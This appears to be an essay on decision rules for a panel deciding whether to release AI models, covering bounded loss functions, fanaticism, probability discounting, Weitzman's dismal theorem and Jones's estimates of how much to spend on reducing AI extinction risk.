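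When the prior is high, a possible flaw barely changes the estimated risk. If experts put the risk at 10%, a floor of 1 in 100,000 changes it to about 10.001%. But the flaw matters a great deal when a developer claims to have shown that a model is safe. If that argument fails, the panel is left with its prior, which may be 1% for an AI model, rather than the tiny probability most physicists would give for a collider.

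Suppose that one such argument in ten has a serious flaw, and that a sound one would reduce the danger to nearly zero. With a 1% prior, the floor is then 0.1%, and the panel should refuse any model once R exceeds about 1,000. Each further independent argument of the same quality raises that limit tenfold. To release a model at an R of a million, the panel would need at least four such arguments in total, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all share a flaw.

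## Does a bounded loss function keep the rule from always acting?

Collecting more evidence raises R*, the cost ratio beyond which the panel refuses every model. The panel could instead lower R by limiting how bad it will count any disaster as being. Decision theorists call a measure of harm with such a limit a bounded loss function. If K is the cost of a false alarm and M is the most that a miss can count for, R never exceeds M/K, so the threshold never falls below:

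**K/(K + M)**

Suppose a disaster would really be a million times as bad as a false alarm. With the panel's 1% prior and its original test, a clean result leaves a 0.112% probability of danger, and without a ceiling the panel restricts every model. A ceiling of 500K puts the threshold at 1 in 501, or about 0.2%, so the panel again releases models that pass the test. A ceiling of 10,000K puts it at about 0.01%, so the panel restricts every model, as it would with no ceiling.

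Bounding the loss at M always keeps R finite, but it prevents blanket prohibition only if M/K is below R*, which changes with the prior.

| Prior | R* | Ceiling of 500K | Ceiling of 10,000K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | Restrict every model | Restrict every model |
| 1% | 891 | Follow the test | Restrict every model |
| 0.1% | 8,991 | Follow the test | Restrict every model |
| 0.01% | 89,991 | Release every model | Follow the test |

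A low ceiling on the loss can also make the panel ignore warnings. If the prior probability of danger is 0.01%, a warning raises it to about 0.09%, which is still below the 0.2% threshold, so the panel releases the model. Without the ceiling, the expected loss from that release is about 900 times the loss from a false alarm.

Better evidence can justify release even when the ceiling is high. With a ceiling of 10,000K, release requires R* above 10,000. Starting from a 1% prior, three independent clean campaigns raise R* to about 72,000. But if the tests share a weakness that holds R* at 9,900, the panel still refuses every model.

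### Reasons to accept a ceiling

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which gives an expected gain of 100 days. Because Pascal sees no limit to the value of a longer happy life, he hands over the wallet.

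The panel could be tricked in the same way. If someone claimed that a harmless-looking model would cause a loss as large as that from 10¹⁸ false alarms, and the panel gave the claim one chance in 10¹⁶ of being true, under the rule it would have to restrict the model. Capping the loss anywhere below about 10¹⁶ K, where K is the loss from one false alarm, prevents this.

*Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes another way to resist a mugger, in this case one who threatens to simulate people and torture them, which is to ignore all blackmail. That policy doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who only makes promises, or against an accident that nobody is threatening to cause.

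Pascal is also wrong to agree to a probability before he hears the offer. He had reasoned better earlier, when he thought the mugger much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability of a claim falls at least as fast as its size grows, the expected loss stops growing and the loss function doesn't need a ceiling. This is a reasonable way to treat a stranger's promises, but a pandemic warning doesn't become less credible in proportion to the number of people the virus could reach.

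The St Petersburg gamble raises an older problem that doesn't involve a mugger. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes *n* tosses, the loss equals that of 2ⁿ false alarms. There is a 1/2 chance of losing 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite even though every possible loss is finite. Under the rule, the gamble is therefore worse than any of its possible outcomes, and the panel would take any precaution against even the smallest chance of facing it.

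If the loss is capped at the equivalent of 500 false alarms, the gamble's expected loss is about 10 false alarms, and the panel should act only if the chance of facing the gamble is above about 9%. Raising the cap to a million increases the expected loss to only about 21.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces the general form of this problem to the mathematician Karl Menger. The original St Petersburg gamble paid out money, but Menger observed in 1934 that the paradox returns for any unbounded measure of value, because we can choose prizes whose value doubles each time. The paper credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with the related point that unbounded measures violate the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, a small enough chance of a worse loss is always preferable to a certain smaller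 loss, but no chance of a St Petersburg gamble over losses is small enough.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for rational choice also imply a bounded measure of value, as Peter Fishburn pointed out in 1970, so anyone who accepts them has to accept some ceiling. The axioms rule out an infinite R, such as Mathews's in 1976, but they allow a ceiling of 10³⁰ K as well as one of 500K. The panel therefore can't use them to determine whether its own ceiling is below 891K.

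### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that a ceiling has serious drawbacks of its own. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The expected number of years rises from 1 to 9.99, so the trade looks excellent. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, and keeps offering trades on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

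Each trade seems worth making, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three faults:

- A *reckless* theory gives up any certain good for a tiny chance of something sufficiently large.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability in return for a payoff that is larger by any amount.
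- A *non-transitive* theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

They note that the same choice arises for losses, which is the version the panel faces. The table shows three successive steps, with losses measured in false alarms.

| Size of disaster | Probability | Expected loss, no ceiling | Expected loss, ceiling of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 997 | 498.5 |
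| 10,000 | 99.6% | 9,960 | 498.0 |

Without a ceiling, each row is about ten times worse than the one above it. If the table continued for 50,000 steps, the panel would still rather accept a certain false alarm than a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of disaster. With the ceiling, the panel prefers the last row to the one above it, accepting a disaster ten times as large in return for cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point.

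Beckstead and Thomas test timid theories with an example in which the good outcome is already unlikely, so the theories can't be defended on the grounds that a near-certain outcome is worth protecting. The example starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first exchange replaces this with a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The second replaces that with a 9.9% chance of saving 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 998. If anyone is saved, each exchange almost certainly multiplies the number of lives saved by ten, and at worst it reduces the number by one. After 1,000 exchanges, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and no chance of saving anyone otherwise. Anyone who judges this no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 has to deny that one of the exchanges is an improvement or give up transitivity.

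### What a ceiling does near the top

A panel would probably want the counted harm to level off gradually instead of stopping suddenly at 500. Suppose it counts a harm equal to *x* false alarms as 500*x*/(500 + *x*). A harm of 10 then counts as 9.8, a harm of 500 counts as 250, and every harm counts as less than 500.

Under this function, a certain disaster of size 50,000 counts as a loss of 495.05. A 99% chance of a disaster of size 5 million counts as 494.95, so the panel would choose the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas find this extreme risk-seeking among very bad outcomes especially implausible. They also doubt that harm levels off, since a further year of suffering doesn't seem any less bad when many have come before it.

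The panel's decisions would also depend on events that it cannot affect. If unrelated disasters, perhaps in another century, have already caused a harm of size *b*, the highest possible cost ratio is about 500 + *b*. With *b* = 1,000, a false alarm adds a ninth as much loss as it did before, and an enormous new disaster adds a third as much, so the ratio can reach about 1,500. That is above 891, so the panel would switch from following its test to restricting every model.

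Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because a decision today would depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The panel could avoid it by applying the ceiling only to the harm its own decisions cause. It would then have to choose whether to apply the ceiling to each decision separately or to all of them together. Ten disastrous releases would count as almost 5,000 under the first method and less than 500 under the second.

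A ceiling on the loss also doesn't fully remove the excessive focus on long odds. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that nobody can reject every long-odds gamble while accepting three plausible principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that they meet a minimal requirement to prefer better outcomes, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

The panel's function satisfies all three, so it must sometimes favour a long shot, which it does when things are already very bad. If a disaster of size 5 million were certain, the panel would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of preventing all of it to a guaranteed reduction of 1,000. Without the ceiling, the guaranteed reduction would be worth 200 times as much as that chance.

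### Should huge stakes dominate?

Some philosophers conclude that having no ceiling is better. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for nearly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of producing infinitely many happy lives. He argues that funding the research is better, however small the chance.

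He begins by questioning the intuition that this must be wrong, since intuitions that fail at 1% are poor guides at one in a trillion. People often treat even a 1% risk as zero. In one experiment he cites, many participants considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

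Wilkinson also argues that multiplying every value in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. A ceiling of 500 false alarms breaks this principle. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a 1% chance of losing 400, the panel takes the certain loss, because the gamble has an expected loss of 4. If both losses are a thousand times larger, the ceiling reduces the certain loss to 500 and the gamble's expected loss to 5, so the panel takes the gamble. Supporters of a ceiling can accept this, since a ceiling is meant to treat large and small losses differently. Wilkinson replies that each additional life is worth as much as the last, so the size of the total should make no difference.

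Wilkinson considers his Indology objection stronger still. It relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism thinks a particular long shot is no better than a modest certain gain, and is also very uncertain how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough, adding the valley's unknown value to both options makes the long shot stochastically dominant and therefore better. Yet if researchers discovered exactly what happened there, the long shot would be no better, whatever they found. The person has to choose an option they know they would no longer prefer if they learned the valley's history.

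Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose there are two separate St Petersburg gambles, with prizes instead of losses, and every prize in one of them is made slightly larger. The improved gamble is better by stochastic dominance, so a fanatic chooses it. But it will pay some finite prize, and whatever that prize is, the fanatic would then rather have the other gamble, whose coin has not been tossed. So the fanatic also makes a choice that learning the result would always reverse.

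Russell proves that stochastic dominance and Wilkinson's principle against such reversals together imply that fanaticism is false, so Wilkinson's premises are inconsistent. Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is wrong, and says that every consistent position he found is very strange. He also defines negative fanaticism, the version that concerns the panel, as the view that for any certain loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss at that probability is worse. He thinks it natural, though not logically necessary, to accept both versions or neither.

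### Being unsure whether there is a ceiling

A panel may be unsure whether the loss should be bounded. Beckstead and Thomas show that if it treats uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty and maximises expected utility, giving any weight to an unbounded theory makes its own preferences unbounded. Suppose it gives 99% weight to a ceiling of 500 and 1% to a theory that counts the disaster in full, as equal to a million false alarms. If both theories use the same units, the weighted loss is 495 + 10,000, or 10,495. That is far above 891, so the panel restricts every model even though it is 99% sure of a ceiling that would let it release some.

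Beckstead and Thomas suggest this may be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty. Under an alternative they mention, a decision-maker follows whichever theory it considers most likely to be right, so this panel would use the ceiling of 500. But its policy could then reverse if its confidence in that theory fell from 51% to 49%.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), Schwitzgebel draws a more radical lesson from the paradox. He argues that we can sometimes ignore formal decision theory without being irrational, and should do so when it leads to bad results. This may be good advice for an individual, but a regulator would still need to explain why the theory works for one model and breaks for the next, since a developer refused a licence could reasonably ask.

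### Ignoring small probabilities

Instead of capping the loss, the panel could treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended it in 2019, calls it Nicolausian discounting. Monton argues that maximising expected value makes sense when gains and losses average out over many decisions, but that each of us has only one short life. Wilkinson replies that many people's decisions together determine how the world goes, so unlikely outcomes do occur. The panel is in a similar position if it reviews many models.

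The difficulty with a probability cutoff is that one risk can be divided into several smaller ones. Suppose the panel ignores any danger with a probability below 0.1%. After a clean result the probability of danger is 0.112%, so the panel has to count it, and at R = 1,000,000 it restricts the model. But if the developer's report divides the danger equally between a biological attack and a cyberattack, each has a probability of 0.056%, and the panel ignores both. It then releases the same model on the same evidence, however bad either attack would be.

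Beckstead and Thomas argue that any outcome becomes very improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so a strict cutoff could lead us to ignore everything. They propose, and then criticise, an improved version called tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties.

Dividing a disaster into types no longer helps the developer, because both attacks are among the worst outcomes and the panel adds their probabilities together. The panel ignores 0.1% at each end, so it counts only about 0.012% of the 0.112% probability of disaster, and R* rises from 891 to about 8,200. If that probability fell to 0.099%, the panel would ignore it completely, and no R would be large enough to make it act.

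Tail discounting doesn't solve the same problem across decisions. Suppose the panel reviews 1,000 models, each with an independent 0.09% chance of being dangerous. It ignores the danger every time, although there is a 59% chance that at least one model is dangerous. If it assessed all 1,000 together, it would count most of the risk.

The choice of cutoff is also hard to defend. Nicholas Smith, another supporter of discounting, argues that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so a decision rule should tolerate small errors and let people ignore probabilities close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance should apply to the cutoff itself. If we may ignore probabilities below 0.1%, tolerating small errors should also let us ignore those below 0.2%, then 0.3%, and eventually all of them.

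Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* includes an alternative called knowledge-based discounting, which ignores possibilities that we know will not happen, whatever their probability. This avoids a numerical cutoff, but no one on the panel knows that a model which has passed its tests is harmless. Kosonen also lists a problem for those who accept long shots, which is that a series of trades, known to economists as a money pump, can leave them with a certain loss.

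A probability cutoff of one in a quadrillion would rule out the mugger's threat without changing any of the panel's ordinary decisions. A cutoff of 0.1% would change many of them, but it would also exclude risks that governments regulate, such as the one-in-a-million nuclear waste accidents that Kent's standard is based on.

### Are the probabilities for AI tiny?

Experts and forecasters give probabilities many orders of magnitude above the mugger's odds. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked, in several wordings, for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

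The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that asked about extinction alone, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. The last column of the table shows the value R must exceed for the threshold rule to act on each median.

| Who answered | Question | Median | Act if R is above |
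|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment? | 5% | 19 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 19 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 10% | 9 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | 3% | 32 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | 0.38% | 262 |

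The wording of the questions affects these numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Both surveys also predate the most capable current systems. But even the superforecasters' median is above the 0.2% threshold that a ceiling of 500K allows, so neither that ceiling nor a cutoff of 0.1% would lead the rule to dismiss the danger.

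These are probabilities for the whole technology, so a false alarm would mean restricting AI in general, a far greater loss than delaying one model. That makes R much smaller than it would be for a single release. The probability for a single release is smaller too. If the researchers' 5% were spread evenly over 1,000 models, each would have about a 1 in 19,500 chance of causing the disaster. A panel with a 0.1% cutoff or a ceiling of 10,000K would release all of them, while a panel that counted the disaster as a million false alarms would refuse them all.

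The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, because the most capable models are probably the most dangerous. If ten of the 1,000 models carried nearly all the risk, each of the ten would have about a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster. The panel should then restrict those ten even with a ceiling of 500K, if it could identify them.

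## What happens when a catastrophe is given a price?

A panel could set a ceiling on the loss by pricing each life, as Posner did when he put a cost on extinction. US policy uses about $10 million for the *value of a statistical life*, the sum that people or regulators will pay to prevent one expected death.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) needed to put a price on catastrophe because his calculations gave an infinite answer without one. He called this result the dismal theorem.

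### The dismal theorem

Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and found about a 5% chance of more than 7°C. After roughly allowing for the further greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, he put the chance of more than 10°C at 5% and of more than 20°C at 1%. He admitted that these guesses were crude, but his theorem shows why they matter so much.

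The uncertain quantity in his model is consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from warming. He uses the logarithm of consumption, so a fall of one unit divides consumption by about 2.7. Suppose this logarithm follows a bell curve. If we knew the curve's standard deviation, a fall of six standard deviations would have a probability of about 1 in a billion, and we could safely ignore it.

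But we have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than our estimate. To allow for this, we average over many possible bell curves, some much wider than others, which gives a curve called the Student t distribution. It has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. After ten observations, a fall of six estimated spreads has a probability of about 1 in 15,000. After a hundred, the probability is about 1 in 60 million, still 16 times what it would be if we knew the spread.

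Weitzman then asks how bad the extreme outcomes are. Economists often assume that people have constant relative risk aversion, so that losing half of one's consumption is equally serious for rich and poor. Weitzman sets the index of risk aversion at 2, which makes an extra unit of consumption worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. The value of an extra unit, called marginal utility, grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

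Suppose the spread, estimated from ten observations, is one unit. A fall of 11 units makes an extra unit of consumption 7.4 times as valuable as a fall of 10 does, but is only about 60% less likely. It therefore adds nearly three times as much to the expected value of extra consumption. Each further step adds more than the last, so the total is infinite. If the spread were known, the larger fall would be about 36,000 times less likely than the smaller one, and the total would be finite.

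More observations only postpone the point at which the contributions start to grow. Society should therefore give up almost anything now to secure a little more consumption in the future, which amounts to an infinite R in the threshold rule. Weitzman called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether applying it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

### A cap taken from the value of a life

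Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which a society counts as dead and its losses stop growing. He derives the minimum from λ, the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death. For an individual, he puts λ at about 100 years' worth of consumption, which makes the minimum about 1% of today's level. He thinks λ should be much higher for the "value of statistical civilization".

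In his example, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, so society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid it. Under his utility function, this share is qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability of catastrophe. The table shows the share for other values.

| λ | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Share worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk | Share worth giving up to avoid a 0.01% risk |
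|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 50% |

The right amount to spend on averting a 0.01% risk could be almost nothing or half of everything people consume, depending on λ, which nobody can observe. Weitzman accepted this, and thought λ might be known to within a factor of ten at best. He warned that removing the infinity still leaves large numbers that depend on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand".

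Martin Weitzman did not apply his dismal theorem to every conceivable disaster. His list of nightmare scenarios included strangelets and runaway computer systems, but he felt, on what he called little more than raw intuition, that climate change was more serious. He pointed out that nature had already tried countless combinations of genes, which gives some reason in advance to expect no catastrophe from genetically modified crops. He knew of no similar reason for climate change. He recommended more research into how fat the tail of possible climate outcomes is and how society could thin it quickly in an emergency.

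### Economists' replies

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem's assumptions are very strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's uncapped utility function, society should spend the money even if the probability of impact were 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive.

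He also tested how fat the tail has to be to make the expected loss infinite. When he applied a fat tail to consumption itself instead of its logarithm, the loss was finite for some combinations of tail and risk aversion and infinite for others. The tail of past collapses in consumption did not seem fat enough to make it infinite. He also used the record of the Earth's ancient climate to set a secure, though high, upper limit on warming. He concluded that "no loaded gun" had been found, but that other unlikely disasters still deserved attention.

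His most useful objection for a panel is that the theorem shows the expected loss is infinite but not how much of that loss a precaution would remove, which is what a decision depends on. If no available policy could stop the very worst asteroids, their probability would not affect the decision.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Pindyck argues that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility has a limit, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed forecast can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

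In a simplified example, one forecast gives a 10% chance that consumption halves. Another gives a 3% chance that it halves and a 1% chance that it falls to a thousandth of today's level. If an extra unit of consumption today is worth 1, its expected worth is 1.3 under the first forecast and about 10,000 under the second. If its worth is capped at 10, the second figure falls to 1.18, and the first forecast gives more reason to spend. With a cap above 22, the second forecast again gives more reason to spend.

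Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews these and other criticisms and finds only those of the utility function convincing. Several economists had objected that an infinite value for the first unit of consumption moved to the future implies only that society should move some of its consumption, not all. Millner agrees but notes that this assumes the transfer is certain to work. If spending only makes extreme warming less likely, the tail may stay fat at every level of spending. With a common damage formula and one published estimate of how the climate responds, the expected loss remains infinite when risk aversion is above 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, the threshold is about 1.15.

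Other critics questioned the fat tail itself. Millner shows that another equally reasonable way of representing ignorance before seeing any data produces a thin tail. Physics may also limit the warming possible by a given date, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature. But that limit rises with time, and at some temperature people would have nothing left to consume. Millner notes that the standard damage formulas allow some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

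Replacing the standard utility function removes the infinity, and Millner gives a family of functions that makes policy fairly insensitive to the tail. Society would still have to decide how bad a catastrophe is. Asking its members may not settle this, because Millner shows that combining their preferences can make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even if it is only finitely bad for each person. A tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can cause this.

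### Can a civilisation have a price?

In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, the philosopher David Frank (2017) notes that it is already unclear whether policy should rely on values of life inferred from people's behaviour. A "value of statistical civilization" adds a further difficulty, because the end of a civilisation may be worse than the sum of the deaths. Any figure will be somewhat arbitrary, and the results are very sensitive to it.

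Frank nevertheless thinks that economists who advise governments may have a duty to include the fat tail. He describes a "mitigation catastrophe", the economic version of blanket prohibition, in which society pays an arbitrarily large amount to prevent an extremely improbable disaster. He thinks a plausible ceiling would avoid this, because people will not pay unlimited sums to reduce their risk of death and have other legitimate uses for the money.

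Even when the possible loss is capped, the fat tail can change a policy a great deal. Frank cites a 2011 study by Simon Dietz that capped the loss at 99% of consumption and estimated the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $224 to $445, depending on emissions and the weight given to future people. The US government had used the same climate model to estimate about $43, but it gave the future less weight, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

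Frank mainly argues that the cost of too much caution about climate change is better known and easier to manage than the consequences of too much optimism. Whether that is true depends on the precaution. Economists have estimated the cost of a carbon tax, but the cost of forgoing a new technology is much harder to estimate.

### Pricing the risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within the next two decades. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year of average income (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of national income a year. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

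Jones compares a 1% chance that everyone dies with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) during the pandemic, mostly by limiting their own activity. The comparison treats the 1% chance as equivalent to the certain death of one person in a hundred, because the risk to each individual is the same, so it gives no weight to the loss of future generations. Jones concedes that 4% was not necessarily the right amount to spend on Covid.

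His model estimates how much a typical person should spend on safety before a danger that arrives once, in about ten years. In the main version, half of the 1% risk is unavoidable, and spending reduces the other half. Spending a full year's GDP would halve this avoidable risk, and each further year's GDP would halve what remains. The table shows the model's recommended yearly spending when one assumption changes at a time.

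| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
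| Future people count as much as one extra present generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending in the model averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was small or hard to reduce, and at least 1% in 65% of them.

However, the recommendations in the March 2025 version of the paper look too high given that Jones prices a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years' income, or $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at that price.

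The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so each life counts for ten times too much. With consistent units, optimal spending in the main version is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. Optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, and the original 15.8% at a risk of 10%.

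The result also depends on how well spending works, which nobody has measured. The main version of Jones's model implies that spending 1% of a year's US output, or nearly $300 billion, would remove 0.7% of the avoidable risk. That spending would be worthwhile if it removed about 1.7%. If some cheap safety measures work much better than Jones assumes, they are worth paying for even when the risk is 1%.

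### The threshold in dollars

Jones asks how much to spend on safety while AI development continues. The panel has to decide whether to stop a model, but it can use the same price for a life. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80 quadrillion. If delaying a model costs $10 billion, R is 8 million, and the panel should delay any model with more than about a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone. If the precaution costs a year of world output, roughly $110 trillion, R is about 730 and the threshold is 0.14%.

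The US figure is higher than those most countries use, partly because people with lower incomes can pay less to reduce a risk. It is about 118 times US output per person. Applying the same multiple to average output per person worldwide (about $13,750) gives $1.6 million a life.

| Value of one life | Value of 8 billion lives | Threshold for a $10 billion delay | Threshold for a year of world output |
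|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 8 million | 0.14% |
| $1.6 million | $13 quadrillion | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.84% |

The lower value barely matters for a single delay. With a 1% prior, the panel would need six independent clean test campaigns to release a model under the US figure and five under the lower one. For a precaution that costs a year of world output, the difference can decide the matter. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, which is above the first threshold and below the second. The AI experts' median of 3% is above both. (Posner's $50,000 a death would raise the threshold to about 22%, above all the medians.)

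These thresholds assume that the precaution removes the danger completely. If it prevents only one disaster in ten, R is a tenth as large, and the thresholds under the US figure rise to about 1 in 800,000 and 1.4%.

Putting a price on catastrophe sets a ceiling on the loss, but that ceiling is far higher than the ones that let the panel release tested models. A ceiling of 500 false alarms, at $10 billion each, comes to $5 trillion, or $625 for each of 8 billion lives. No government values its citizens' lives at so little, so the usual values of a life imply a much higher ceiling. With those values, the panel can justify a release only if it has much better evidence of safety or if a delay would cost far more than $10 billion.

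The price is also less reliable for large risks than for small ones. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and $80 quadrillion is more than 700 years of world output. Weitzman's formula allows for this. If λ is 100, avoiding a 1% risk is worth half a year's consumption, whereas simple multiplication gives a full year's. For a 1 in 8 million risk, the two methods give almost the same answer.

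The total also depends on whose lives the panel counts. If the panel included the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's example at $10 million each, the threshold for a $10 billion delay would fall to 1 in 100 trillion. Pricing each life therefore limits the loss only if the panel also limits the number of lives it counts.

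## How much extinction risk would faster growth from AI be worth?

The dollar thresholds compare extinction with the cost of a delay or with one year's world output. Refusing advanced AI permanently could cost much more, because people would give up any faster growth it might have brought. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large an extinction risk that growth would justify. The detailed figures come from the earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

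### The planner's choice

An imaginary planner decides once, on everyone's behalf, whether to use AI. Without it, consumption per person grows by 2% a year, as it has in the United States for 150 years. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a chance δ that AI kills everyone at the start. Jones gives extinction a value of zero. If V₀ is the value of the future without AI, and V_AI is its value with AI when everyone survives, the planner should use AI as long as (1 − δ) × V_AI is greater than V₀. The cutoff is therefore:

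**δ\* = 1 − V₀/V_AI**

The threshold rule applies here too, with refusing AI as the action. A miss means accepting AI that causes extinction, which destroys a future worth V₀. A false alarm means refusing AI that would have been safe, which forgoes a gain of V_AI − V₀. The ratio of these losses, R, is V₀/(V_AI − V₀), so the threshold 1/(1 + R) equals δ*.

To value a future, Jones needs to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. If a person with 40 years left has a life worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. So the planner treats losing a year of life as equal to losing about six years' consumption.

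### A ceiling on how good life can get

The answer also depends on γ, the index of risk aversion, which Weitzman set at 2. It describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1 and seven eighths if γ is 3. The table shows the value of a year of life at different levels of consumption, in units of one year's consumption today.

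| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, a year's value is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. However rich people become, the value never exceeds 7, and it is already 6 for the average American. The value has an upper limit for any γ above 1, because the value of each extra dollar then falls so fast that even infinitely many dollars would add only a finite amount of value. At γ = 1, the value rises with the logarithm of consumption, slowly but without limit.

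Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 2% a year: 1% for impatience, net of births, and 1% for deaths. At γ = 2, a life at the ceiling for ever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall from the ceiling, 1/c, shrinks by 2% a year under ordinary growth, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 and V₀ is 325. With 10% growth, the discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8.3, and V_AI is about 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or about 4.9%.

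### The cutoffs

Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, and one that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. For the first row he uses γ = 1.01, which puts the ceiling on utility so high that it hardly matters.

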